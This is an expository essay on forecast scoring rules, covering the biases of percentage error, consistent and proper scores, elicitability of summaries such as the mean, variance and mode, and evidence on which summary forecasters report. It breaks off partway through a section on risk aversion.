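Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, warn against using mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for two common purposes, selecting a forecasting method and rewarding forecasters for accuracy. For example, the average roll of a fair die is 3.5, but always forecasting 3.5 gives a MAPE of 71%. Always forecasting 2 gives 52%, the lowest of any constant forecast, even though two-thirds of rolls are higher than 2.

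In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, Tofallis (2015) argues that analysts who use mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) to choose among competing prediction methods systematically pick those whose predictions are too low. He adds that practitioners generally don't know this.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* examines ways of combining stock price forecasts into one number. Methods that always give a number below the mean or median of the individual forecasts generally scored better on measures that divide the error by the outcome, while methods that give a number above the mean or median ranked higher when the error was divided by the forecast. A firm could therefore make either kind of method rank higher by choosing the divisor, and would not learn which method is more useful to an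 investor.

Software engineering researchers had a similar worry about the average proportional error, which they call the "mean magnitude of relative error", or MMRE. Statisticians such as Gneiting instead use "relative error" for the penalty that divides by the forecast. *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002) found that MMRE does not select the best prediction model, and concluded that 15 to 25 years of results on such models were unreliable. That conclusion may go too far, because MMRE will often rank competing models correctly when their errors have similar spread and one model is clearly better. Determining how many published rankings it got wrong would require the original data.

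For anyone trying to judge beliefs, the worst consequence is that percentage error can be lower for false beliefs than for correct ones. If both engineers report their medians, the one with correct beliefs says 16 weeks and has an average proportional error of 39.8%, while the one who underestimates every repair time by a third says about 10.7 weeks and has an error of 37.7%. If both report their means, the gap is far wider, with errors of 69.7% for the first and 39.8% for the second. A firm that promotes whoever has the lower MAPE would promote the second engineer.

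The first engineer could win by reporting 12 weeks, which lowers her score to 34.9%. But she has to know how the firm will score her and be willing to adjust her answer to suit. If she reports what she believes is the middle of her range, she gets a worse score.

### The case for it

Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, accept the mathematics but draw a narrower conclusion. They say percentage error is a proper measure for estimates of a software project's *most likely* effort, but the wrong one for estimates of its median or mean effort. "Proper" here means what statisticians call consistent, which is that the expected penalty is lowest when the estimator reports the summary the client asked for. Their result requires effort to be approximately lognormally distributed, which they argue is reasonable in many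 software projects, and they illustrate it with data from real ones.

This result is useful because the mode of a continuous quantity is hard to score in general. If programmers' beliefs are lognormal, a manager who asks them for the most likely number of hours can score their estimates by ordinary percentage error, without deciding how close an estimate must be to count as correct.

Another right-skewed distribution shows how much the result depends on the lognormal shape. Suppose a machine breaks down at random, once a week on average, and someone has to forecast the time until the second breakdown. The density of that time is y·exp(−y), with a mean of 2 weeks, a median of about 1.68 and a mode of exactly 1. Multiplying the density by 1/y leaves exp(−y), whose median is about 0.69. The best report under percentage error is therefore 31% below the most likely value, so a forecaster who honestly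 reports the mode does not get the best expected score. The best report can also differ from the mode in the five-value belief. If 16 weeks were slightly more likely than the other durations, the mode would be 16, but the best report under percentage error would still be 12.

The lognormal approximation therefore has to hold near the low end, where the factor 1/y is large. It is hardest to verify there, because few projects finish in a small fraction of the expected time. It also has to describe the uncertainty about each individual project. A histogram of hours across a firm's past projects mixes small jobs with large ones, so it can look lognormal even if the uncertainty about any single job has some other shape.

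The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both accept that percentage error rewards numbers below the median when the belief is lognormal. Whether that makes an estimate "too low" depends on which number the client wanted. A client who adds up the estimates to set a budget needs means. With σ = 0.8, estimates that minimise expected percentage error would lead her to set aside about 38% of what she should expect to spend. A client who wants to know what a typical smooth-running project looks like may be content with the mode. Jørgensen and colleagues defend the measure only where the estimator was aiming for the most likely value. This covers few of the forecasts that people score this way, since most sales forecasts, for example, feed into orders and budgets.

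### Scoring the ratio instead

The usual remedy still allows for the size of the quantity, as a percentage does, but removes the one-sided limit. Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) took a step in this direction by arguing that accuracy in software estimation depends on the ratio z = estimate/actual. They showed that MMRE measures the spread of z but gives little information about its centre. An estimator also wants to know the centre, which shows whether the estimates run high or low.

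Tofallis takes the logarithm of the same ratio, ln(x/y). An estimate of double the true value scores +0.69 and an estimate of half the true value scores −0.69, so squaring the score or taking its absolute value treats them alike. In his simulations, where errors grew with the quantity, this measure was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model. The simulations favour his measure because he generated the data with multiplicative errors, which become additive in logs. But many prices, durations and sales figures do vary more when they are large, so the test is fair for the uses he has in mind.

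He also proves that a least-squares regression on this measure predicts the geometric mean, whereas a model fitted to minimise MAPE predicts no simple statistic. The squared log ratio gives about 19.3 weeks for the engineer, and the absolute log ratio gives the median, 16 weeks. When the two engineers report their medians, the absolute log ratio also ranks them correctly, averaging 0.49 for the one with correct beliefs and 0.62 for the other.

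A log ratio still does not reward reporting the mean. With a lognormal belief, the median is the best report under both versions, so a budget built by adding up such estimates would be 27% short on average when σ is 0.8, compared with 62% under percentage error. A log ratio is also undefined when either number is zero, so a shop that sells none of some product on most days cannot use it.

Another repair, the "symmetric" percentage error, stays closer to the original. It divides the error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* traces the idea to Makridakis in 1993, and early forecasting competitions used it heavily. The measure depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so a forecast k times too high gets the same penalty as one k times too low. For a lognormal belief, the best report is therefore again the median. For the engineer's five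 durations, the best report is 16 weeks.

The review also lists Kim and Kim's 2016 version, which takes the arctangent of the percentage error. This caps the penalty for an overestimate at twice the largest possible penalty for an underestimate, and the engineer's best report is still 12 weeks. A third variant, the weighted percentage error, divides the total absolute error over many forecasts by the total of the outcomes. With many forecasts, the total of the outcomes hardly depends on any one of them, so each forecaster does best by reporting roughly her median.

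New variants still appear. In *Know Your Errors!*, Kolassa (2025) comments on a modified symmetric error proposed by Slawek Smyl and recommends using simulation to find out how any error metric behaves in a variety of situations. This is good advice, because small changes to a formula can have effects its inventor did not intend.

One such change is to take the median of the errors across forecasts instead of the mean. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory on models of the Earth's radiation belts, recommends two measures that do this. The first, the "median symmetric accuracy", takes the median size of the log ratios and converts it back to a percentage. The second measures bias by taking the median of the log ratios with their signs kept.

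Used alone, the first measure would bring back the incentive to estimate low. The size of the worst misses doesn't affect a median, so the engineer only needs to be close to three of her five durations. If she reports about 12.6 weeks, she is within 27% of 10, 12 and 16, and her median error over many repairs is 27%. If she reported 16 weeks, it would be 50%. The second measure detects this bias, because it is zero for an estimator who reports her true median but shows that a report of 12.6 weeks is typically about 21% low.

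## Matching the question to the score

Gneiting used a simulation to show how misleading it can be to compare forecasters who haven't been told how their errors will be scored. The simulated forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset. Each value is the square of a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. The distribution's variance on each day is 0.20 times the previous day's value, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.05. The long-run average value is 1, but most values are well below that and a few are far above it.

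The statistician knows this process and reports the true mean for each day, which equals that day's variance. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. These are their average penalties over 100,000 forecasts, with the best in each column in bold:

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Proportional error | Forecast-relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
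| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | **0.87** |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | **0.96** | **14,000** | 19.24 |

The statistician is obviously the most skilled of the three, but she wins only on squared error.

Under absolute error the best report is the median, which for this distribution is 0.455 times the mean. The statistician's forecast is more than twice that, and it is too high on about 68% of days. The pessimist's forecast is usually far too low, but when the day's variance is 1, his expected absolute error is 0.962, about the same as the statistician's 0.968. The statistician does better on volatile days, but calm days are more common.

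The huge proportional errors come from days when the asset is worth almost nothing. On such a day the error is roughly the forecast divided by the outcome, so a forecaster's average error is nearly proportional to the number he reports. The optimist's number is 100 times the pessimist's, and so is his average error. These averages do not converge, because the expected error is infinite for any fixed positive forecast. When Ziegel (2025), in *Point predictions and elicitability*, reran the simulation for a summer school, the three forecasters finished in the same order on every score, but their proportional errors were 13 to 15 times smaller.

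Forecast-relative error favours the optimist because the relative error of an overestimate can never exceed 100%. His average relative error is his average absolute error divided by his forecast of 5. The pessimist's is divided by 0.05, so an average absolute error of 0.96 becomes a relative error of about 19, or 1,900%.

Gneiting then adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows but adapts his report to each score. He reports the day's variance under squared error, 0.455 times the variance under absolute error, a number very close to zero under proportional error and 2.366 times the variance under forecast-relative error. His average scores are 5.07, 0.86, 1.00 and 0.75, respectively. He ties with the statistician on squared error and beats all three other forecasters on the remaining scores, so her losses there are not due to a lack of knowledge.

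### Announcing the score or naming the summary

Gneiting proposes two remedies. A client can announce the scoring function before the forecaster answers, or she can name the summary she wants, such as the mean or the 75th percentile, and use a scoring function that suits it.

A client who announces the score only has to know how much different errors would hurt her. The client who books a substitute machine, for example, could show the engineer the price of an unused week and of an extra week without mentioning percentiles. The forecaster, however, has to work out which report minimizes her expected penalty, which is hard to do in one's head for a penalty like proportional error, and she has to care enough about that expected penalty to do it.

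If the client asks for a specific summary, such as the 75th percentile, the forecaster doesn't need to work out any penalties. She only has to understand what a 75th percentile is, find it in her own belief and report it. The client has to know which summary her decision requires and choose a score that suits it, rather than default to her firm's usual measure. If she asks for a mean but ranks the answers by absolute error, she recreates the statistician's problem.

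Forecasting competitions often use several scores at once. Gneiting advises letting people enter a different number for each score if the scores have different optimal reports.

Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, reports that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for daily maximum temperatures without a policy on which summary to give or how errors would count. This became awkward when the bureau wanted to compare their forecasts with automated ones. A team at the bureau therefore worked out how to count errors from what the public seemed to mind, relying partly on anecdotes. The team preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. It also preferred one error of 9°C and one perfect forecast to one error of 8°C and one of 4°C.

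Absolute error violates the first preference, since its average is 1 for the five small errors and 0.8 for the single larger one. Squared error violates the preference about large errors, with averages of 40.5 and 40. The team chose *Huber loss*, which is half the squared error for misses up to some size *a*, and *a*·|*x* − *y*| − *a*²/2 for larger ones. When *a* is 3°C, Huber loss satisfies both preferences. Its optimal report shifts from the median to the mean as *a* goes from very small to very large.

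This is a sensible way to find a penalty when the users are the general public and nobody can quantify the harm an error does, but it cannot correct forecasts already made. A forecaster who had been issuing medians would do slightly worse under the new score than an automated system tuned to it, even if both had the same information.

### Consistent scores and elicitable summaries

A scoring function is *consistent* for a summary if a person who reports that summary of her belief can never lower her expected penalty by reporting something else. In symbols, S is consistent for the summary T if

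E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

for t = T(F), for every other report x and for every distribution F in some class. Consistency and optimality are therefore the same relation. Squared error is consistent for the mean because the mean is the optimal report under squared error. But a client who has decided on a summary can now ask which penalties go with it.

The inequality alone is too weak, because a penalty of zero for every report satisfies it for any summary and gives nobody a reason to choose one report over another. A *strictly* consistent scoring function gives every report other than the summary a higher expected penalty. A summary is *elicitable* if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function.

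Whether a score is strictly consistent for a given statistic also depends on the class of distributions. Percentage error, for instance, is strictly consistent for the mode when every belief in the class is lognormal, but not in general when beliefs are merely right-skewed.

### Many scores for the same summary

Squared error is not the only penalty that makes the mean optimal. Take any strictly convex curve φ, one that bends upwards everywhere, and define

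S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)·(y − x).

Geometrically, the penalty is the height of the curve φ at the outcome y above the tangent drawn at the report x. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. Statisticians call the penalties in this family *Bregman functions*, and Gneiting cites a 1971 result by Savage that, under mild conditions, no other penalties are consistent for the mean.

The proof takes one line. If the belief has mean μ, the extra expected penalty for reporting x instead of μ is

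E[S(x, Y)] − E[S(μ, Y)] = φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)·(μ − x).

The extra penalty is the height of the curve above the same tangent at μ. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the penalty is positive unless x = μ.

Choosing φ(t) = −ln t for positive quantities gives a less familiar member, which the economist Patton calls QLIKE:

S(x, y) = y/x − ln(y/x) − 1.

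QLIKE depends only on the ratio of outcome to report, so it has no units, but unlike proportional error it elicits the mean. For the engineer's five durations, the average penalty is 0.31 if she reports 16 weeks, 0.22 if she reports 24 and 0.51 if she reports 58. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so QLIKE penalizes underestimates more heavily, the reverse of proportional error. Gneiting writes that Patton and Sheppard recommend QLIKE for volatility forecasts because tests based on it are better at detecting real differences between forecasters.

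QLIKE is infinite when the outcome is zero, so a shop that sells no units on some days could instead use another Bregman function, y·ln(y/x) − y + x, which equals x when y is zero. Unlike QLIKE, this function has units, so the shop would need to put sales of expensive and cheap products into a common measure before averaging them. Squared error and its constant multiples are the only Bregman functions that penalize equal overestimates and underestimates equally.

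Quantiles have a family of their own. For the quantile at level α, the consistent scores are the *generalised piecewise linear* functions

S(x, y) = (1(x ≥ y) − α)·(g(x) − g(y)),

where g is an increasing function and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if the report is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. With g(t) = t this is the ordinary pinball loss. The function g merely relabels the scale on which the client measures the miss, which leaves the quantile where it was.

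Choosing g(t) = ln t gives a quantile score without units. At α = 3/4, the penalty is 0.75·ln k for an estimate that is too low by a factor of k and 0.25·ln k for one that is too high by the same factor. The engineer's average penalty is 0.29 for a report of 16 weeks, 0.23 for 24 and 0.28 for 58, so her best report is 24 weeks, as it is under pinball loss.

All scores in a family have the same optimal report, but the client's choice among them can matter when forecasters are wrong. Suppose the engineer's five durations are the true distribution, and two rivals are asked for the mean. One reports 16 weeks and the other 34. The report of 16 has the lower average squared error (376 against 412), but the report of 34 has the lower average QLIKE loss (0.27 against 0.31).

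*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains where such reversals come from. A firm that can pay θ now for an uncertain revenue y invests if its forecast x is above θ. The forecast leads to a wrong decision only when θ lies between x and y, which then costs the firm |y − θ|. Every consistent score for the mean is a weighted sum of these losses over all values of θ. Squared error weights every θ equally. QLIKE weights each by 1/θ², so it counts mistakes at low thresholds more heavily, which are the mistakes that come from reporting too low a number.

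Clients can use this to choose a score from the family. If most of their decisions depend on whether a cost exceeds some low threshold, they should prefer a score that puts weight there. If they don't know which thresholds matter, they can plot each forecaster's average loss against θ, a plot Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram. A forecaster whose loss is lower at every θ does better under any consistent score for the mean.

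### The variance and the mode

Some summaries, such as the variance, have no strictly consistent score. Suppose one fault takes either 10 or 14 weeks to repair, with equal probability, and another takes either 20 or 24, also with equal probability. The variance is 4 for each fault. If an engineer doesn't know which fault she has and thinks each is equally likely, her variance is 29, because she is also unsure whether the repair will take around 12 weeks or around 22.

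No penalty can make the variance the best report under all three beliefs. A penalty that did so for each fault alone would make 4 the best report for both. The expected penalty under the mixed belief is the average of the expected penalties for the two faults, so 4 would be the best report there too, but the variance of the mixed belief is 29. Gneiting credits Osband with the general principle that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, every mixture of them must also have that value. The mean and the median satisfy this condition, but the variance does not.

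The difficulty disappears if the client asks for the mean as well. The variance equals E[Y²] − E[Y]², so the mean and the variance together determine the averages of Y and of Y², and each of those is a mean that squared error can elicit. If the engineer reports a mean x and a variance v, she can be charged

(x − y)² + (v + x² − y²)²,

and her expected penalty is lowest when both numbers are honest. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) gives this pair of averages as a simple example of scoring two summaries by adding their separate penalties. The two faults no longer cause a contradiction, because their means differ.

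One drawback of this formula is that it adds squared weeks to the fourth power of weeks, so the balance between its two parts depends on the unit. Fissler and colleagues give a version without that defect:

(x − y)² + y²·ln(y²/(x² + v)) + x² + v − y².

Financial regulators met a similar obstacle with *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. It isn't elicitable alone, but Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that it is elicitable together with the quantile that marks where the worst cases begin. This disproved a conjecture that a pair can be elicited jointly only if, as with the mean and variance, an exact formula converts it into summaries that are elicitable separately. A client worried about very long repairs can therefore ask for the 90th percentile and the average duration beyond it, and score the two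 answers jointly.

The mode satisfies Osband's condition, so the argument that rules out the variance does not apply to it. Heinrich nevertheless showed in 2014 that no score elicits the mode if the belief's density is unrestricted. His proof relied on densities with a tall, thin peak that contains almost no probability, and few real beliefs have densities like that.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no score elicits the mode even when the densities are continuous and have a single peak. Take a density that is almost flat over some interval, with a very slight peak at x₁. A score that elicits the mode must give x₁ a lower expected penalty than any other point x₂. If the peak moves to x₂, the order must reverse. As the peak shrinks, both densities approach the same flat density, so the two reports must have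 equal expected penalties under the flat density. Repeating this argument for many intervals shows that the penalty cannot depend on the report.

The remedy for the variance does not work for the mode. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) shows that no small set of elicitable summaries determines the mode. It can only be approximated, by offering a prize for an estimate within a set distance of the outcome. Dimitriadis and colleagues replace this sharp cut-off with a smooth one, so that the score can be used in statistical tests that depend on the slope of the penalty.

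### Asking for the whole distribution

A client who asks for several quantiles, or for all the probabilities, doesn't have to decide in advance which summary she will need. The four rules below are common ways to score such an answer. In each, lower scores are better, and 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Scoring rule | What the person reports | Penalty for outcome y |
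|---|---|---|
| Sum of quantile losses | Quantiles q₁, …, q_K at levels α₁, …, α_K | Σ (1(q_k ≥ y) − α_k)·(q_k − y) |
| Interval score | The quantiles l and u at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2 | (u − l) + (2/α)·(l − y)·1(y < l) + (2/α)·(y − u)·1(y > u) |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | F(z), the probability of an outcome at or below z, for every z | ∫ (F(z) − 1(z ≥ y))² dz |
| Logarithmic score | A density f, or a probability for each possible value | −ln f(y) |

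Suppose the client asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. From her five durations, the engineer reports 12, 16 and 24 weeks. If the repair takes 24 weeks, her 25th percentile is 12 weeks below the outcome, which adds 0.25 × 12 = 3 to her score. Her median is 8 weeks below, which adds 0.5 × 8 = 4. Her 75th percentile equals the outcome and adds nothing, so her score is 7. The table shows her score for every outcome. It also shows the scores for a report of 15, 16 and 17 weeks, which she might give to look precise, and for the honest report of the engineer who underestimates every duration by a third.

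| Report (weeks) | Outcome 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 58 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 16, 24 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 58 | **16.2** |
| 15, 16, 17 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 62.5 | 17.7 |
| 8, 10.7, 16 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 16.7 | 67.7 | 18.8 |

Feigning precision pays only if the repair takes exactly 16 weeks. On average, it costs her 1.5 points.

The interval score is the sum of the quantile losses for the two ends of an interval, multiplied by 2/α. It equals the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each week between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval adds ten times as much to the score as a week of width. The ends have to be specific quantiles, here the 10th and 90th percentiles, because many intervals contain 80% of the probability. Ziegel notes that prediction intervals in general are not elicitable.

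She also shows why counting how often the intervals contain the outcome isn't enough. On data from a bike-sharing scheme in Washington, six models produced intervals that covered 88% to 90% of outcomes, but their interval scores ranged from 0.79 to 3.30. The worst model's intervals were nearly four times as wide as the best one's. Two models had the same coverage and the same average width but scored 0.79 and 0.93, because the second model's misses were larger.

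The CRPS is twice the average quantile loss over all levels between 0 and 1. If someone claims to be certain of a single number, it equals the absolute error. Unlike squared error applied to the mean, it penalises false certainty. The engineer's expected CRPS is 8.64 if she reports her five values and 13.6 if she claims to be certain of 24 weeks.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The engineer gave each duration a probability of 1/5, so she scores −ln(0.2) = 1.61 whichever of them occurs. If the repair takes 20 weeks, which she thought impossible, her score is infinite. The CRPS would give her some credit for having put probability on 16 and 24 weeks, so a client who cares about near misses may prefer it. The logarithmic score is better suited to events that may never happen, because "never" can be one more outcome with its own probability.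 The CRPS uses the distance between outcomes, and there is no defined distance between "never" and 58 weeks.

Bregman functions can also score probabilities for yes-or-no questions, because the probability of an event is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Squared error applied to these probabilities is the *Brier score*, which the Australian bureau used for its rain forecasts.

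### What a proper score guarantees

The CRPS and the logarithmic score are strictly proper under mild conditions, so forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the whole distribution they believe. Quantile and interval scores reward truthful reporting only of the quantiles being elicited. If those are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, two distributions that share them get the same score, even if one has a far longer tail.

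The guarantee is that honest reporting gives the best expected score under the forecaster's own beliefs, but those beliefs can be wrong. The engineer who underestimates every duration by a third expects an average score of 10.8 from reporting her own quantiles, 8, 10.7 and 16. She would expect a worse average, 12.6, from reporting the correct ones. The scoring rule therefore gives her no reason to change her report, although her score will actually average 18.8. She needs evidence about repairs to correct her belief.

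Over many repairs, the score ranks the better belief first. The engineer with the correct distribution averages 16.2, whereas her rival did better under proportional error when both reported their medians. But the average score doesn't show why a forecaster did badly. Fissler and colleagues split it into three parts: how poorly the reports match the outcomes that typically follow them, how well the reports separate long repairs from short ones, and how uncertain the outcomes themselves are. A forecaster who says 24 weeks for every repair can do perfectly on the first part and score zero on the second. Estimating the parts takes many outcomes, so the split is little help with a single large project.

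All of this assumes that the forecaster wants to minimise her expected penalty. Fissler and colleagues point out that if only the best score wins a prize, she cares instead about the probability of beating her rivals. Suppose two engineers share the same belief, and the one with the smaller squared error on a single repair wins. If one reports the mean, 24 weeks, the other can report 23 and win whenever the repair takes 10, 12 or 16 weeks, which is three times out of five. Reporting 23 instead of 24 raises her expected squared error only from 312 to 313.

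That small rise is a weakness, because even a minor reason to shade the answer can outweigh the score when a misreport is near the optimum. One such reason is fear of a very large penalty. If the engineer could lose her job over one, she might report 34 weeks, midway between her shortest and longest durations. Her average squared error would rise to 412, but the worst possible penalty would fall from 1,156 to 576.

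The guarantee also assumes that the report has no effect on the outcome. An engineer who forecasts how long a repair will take and then does it herself can improve her score by slowing down when she is ahead of her forecast. Even without these problems, whether people respond to a scoring rule as the mathematics implies they should is an empirical question.

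## Which number people report in practice

In 1964 the psychologists Peterson and Miller tested whether people give the optimal report. Their subjects guessed values from a skewed distribution under three penalty schedules, for which the best guesses were the mode, the median and the mean respectively. According to a summary by Dimitriadis and colleagues, people could predict the mode and the median accurately if the incentives were right, but had difficulty with the mean. Their guesses of the mean were biased towards the median.

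One possible reason is that the mean is hard to find by trial and error. If the engineer misses her median by two weeks, her average absolute error rises by about 3%. Missing her mean by two weeks raises her average squared error by only about 1%, an increase that one more or one fewer 58-week repair would hide. Poor arithmetic is a less likely reason. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2012) cite older studies in which people generally estimated the averages of sets of numbers reasonably well. So people can often supply a mean when asked for one, but they seem to find it harder to work out that a penalty calls for one.

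### Guessing from a known distribution

Most people who ask for an estimate want a "best guess" and state no penalty for error. Kröger and Pierrot (2019), in *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, asked for one in a laboratory, where participants predicted the next random draw from a distribution they knew. Mistaken beliefs about the distribution could therefore have little effect on the answers. Most predictions were close to the mean, the median or the mode, and most of those were close to the mode.

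A forecaster who worries more about underestimating than overestimating would choose a fixed percentile, such as the 75th, whatever the shape of the distribution. Only 5% of the predictions followed a percentile, while almost 60% followed a value such as the mean or the mode. This counts against unequal penalties for the two kinds of error as a general explanation of how people answer. But people predicting random draws in a laboratory have little reason to worry more about one kind of error, and a finance ministry's forecaster may have good reason to.

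The mode is a sensible guess for a single draw if only an exact hit counts. In a companion study, *Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions* (2019), the same economists asked for one guess as close as possible to the next six draws. More participants then gave the mean or the median, but most predictions were still near the mode. When asked explicitly for the mean or the median of the six draws, participants shifted their answers towards it. Those who were better with numbers or had more experience did so more precisely.

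A client who asks for a best guess of a right-skewed quantity and budgets that amount could therefore end up far short, even if the person she asked knew the distribution perfectly.

### Professional forecasters

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to ask forecasters for their probability distributions, as is done in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Each quarter, its panel of economists predicts US output and prices for the current year and gives probabilities for ten ranges of growth and of inflation, most of them one percentage point wide. Engelberg and colleagues compared the predictions with the probabilities in 3,173 cases from 116 forecasters between 1992 and 2004.

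A forecaster's probabilities limit where her mean and median can be, but do not determine either exactly. Suppose she gives inflation a 20% chance of being between 0% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 2%, 30% between 2% and 3%, 20% between 3% and 4%, and 10% between 4% and 5%. Her median is between 2% and 3%, because 40% of the probability is below that range and 30% above it. Her mean must be between 1.8%, its value if all the probability in each range were at the bottom, and 2.8%, its value if it were all at the top. The economists assumed that the mode is in the most probable range, here 2% to 3%. A prediction of 2.5% could therefore be her mean, median or mode, but 1.5% is outside the limits for all three.

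The table shows how many predictions fell within the limits for each summary.

| Prediction could be the forecaster's | Growth, first quarter | Growth, fourth quarter | Inflation, first quarter | Inflation, fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 83% | 94% | 82% | 89% |
| Median | 75% | 90% | 79% | 88% |
| Mode | 85% | 92% | 84% | 90% |

These percentages are maximums, because a prediction can fall within the limits for the mean without being the mean. They also don't show that more forecasters report means than medians, because in 363 cases the probabilities set no finite limits on the mean, which makes agreement easier, whereas the limits on the median were always finite. Agreement improves during the year because the forecasters become surer. Only 7% of the growth distributions were confined to one or two ranges in the first quarter, against 59% in the fourth, and the three summaries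 of a narrow distribution must be close together.

Most predictions outside the limits for the mean were too optimistic. Of the 211 growth predictions that could not have been means, 73% were too high, and of the 232 such inflation predictions, 94% were too low. About 10% of all growth predictions and 14% of all inflation predictions were more optimistic than any mean compatible with the forecaster's own probabilities. Reporting the mode can't explain this, because the predictions outside the limits for the mode were also mostly optimistic.

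Some forecasters did this repeatedly. Of those whose growth prediction was above the limits for the mean, 25% were above them again in the next quarter, compared with 9% of those who had been within the limits. Three years later the figures were 26% and 7%, though the 26% comes from only 62 cases. Engelberg and colleagues do not know why it happens. The panel members apparently do not know one another's forecasts when they answer, and the published data do not identify them, which makes a wish to stay close to the crowd or to impress clients a less likely explanation.

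If people summarise their beliefs in different ways, the survey's median prediction may change because the panel's membership changed, not because anyone's view of the economy did. Engelberg and colleagues conclude that surveys should ask for probabilities instead of point predictions. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, extends the warning about interpreting point predictions to forecasts of any uncertain event.

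### The case for keeping the single number

Clements (2012), in *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?*, disagrees with that recommendation. He had found in earlier work that forecasters' point predictions had smaller squared errors than the means of their reported probability distributions. This would be surprising if those distributions accurately recorded sound beliefs, because the mean minimizes expected squared error.

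He offers two explanations. The first is that forecasters are worse at expressing themselves in probabilities. Many rely heavily on judgement and use several methods at once, so the number and the probabilities may come from separate exercises. In a 1991 study of another panel of US forecasters, 51% named judgement as their most important technique. The second explanation is that economists lose something when they convert probabilities for a few wide ranges into a mean.

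To test the first explanation, Clements looked at how forecasters revise their answers during the year. In a simple model of learning, the new forecast is a weighted average:

new forecast = λ·(old forecast) + (1 − λ)·(value suggested by the latest news).

Early in the year, a forecaster should mostly trust her view of the economy's long-run growth, so λ should be high. As the year goes on, current news becomes more informative about the final figure, so λ should fall. The point predictions followed this pattern, but the means of the probability distributions did not fit it well. Clements repeated the analysis with different ways of turning the ranges into a distribution, and his conclusions mostly held.

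The point predictions may also look optimistic because the probabilities are too pessimistic, while the predictions themselves are reasonable. Growth forecasts give this explanation some support. Elliott and colleagues found that most of the survey's forecasters predicted too little growth on average, so if their probabilities implied even less growth, the probabilities were further from the truth. However, the two studies cover different periods, and the more accurate number is not always the one a forecaster believes. If the economy does better than forecasters expect for a decade, those who report more growth than they expect will look more accurate.

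Clements's evidence is a good reason to keep asking for a point prediction alongside the probabilities. It also weakens any attempt to infer from a forecaster's probabilities which summary she uses, since that method assumes that her reported probabilities are what she believes.

### Inferring the summary from outcomes

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid that assumption by comparing predictions with outcomes. Suppose the engineer's belief is correct and she always says 16 weeks. Her forecasts are 8 weeks too low on average, so 16 can't be a rational report of the mean. But two of the five durations are shorter than 16 and two are longer. If each shorter outcome counts as +1 and each longer one as −1, the average is zero, as it should be for a median.

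There is no exact test of this kind for the mode. The economists use an approximation that compares the outcomes just above the forecast with those just below it and gives very little weight to distant ones. If the forecast is at the peak of the distribution, the outcomes just above and just below it should roughly balance.

A forecaster who is too high in good times and too low in bad ones could still produce a zero average. The test therefore multiplies each of these quantities by something the forecaster knew when she answered, and checks that the product also averages zero. It does this for the mean, the median, the mode and every weighted average of the three, and keeps those it cannot reject. When the outcomes are symmetric, it correctly keeps all of them.

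Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the test to the US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of quarterly output and to nearly 4,000 answers to the New York Fed's question about future earnings. The staff forecasts were compatible with the mean, and the test rejected the median and the mode. This makes sense if the staff rely on econometric models, which usually produce means. For the earnings answers, the test rejected the mean and the median, and only the mode and summaries very close to it were compatible with the data.

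The earnings result agrees with the laboratory guesses, but it may have a simpler cause. For many employees, the most likely salary in four months is the present one. A respondent who repeats her current salary without considering alternatives would therefore give the same answer as one who has a full distribution in mind and reports its mode. The test also found that many summaries were consistent with rational forecasts by people with high incomes, but none were for younger respondents with below-median incomes, so some of the younger group probably had mistaken beliefs.

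### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

Experimenters who want honest answers often pay for accuracy, but the optimal report is calculated for a person who cares only about her average payment. A *risk-averse* person will give up some of that average to avoid a very low payment.

Suppose the engineer believes there is an 80% chance that the repair will take no more than 24 weeks, and she has to report a probability r for this. She receives a payment based on the Brier score, which is 100·(1 − (1 − r)²) euros if the repair takes no more than 24 weeks and 100·(1 − r²) euros if it takes longer.

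| Probability reported | Paid if 24 weeks or less | Paid if longer | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €96 | €36 | €84.00 |
| 74% | €93 | €45 | €83.64 |
| 70% | €91 | €51 | €83.00 |
| 50% | €75 | €75 | €75.00 |

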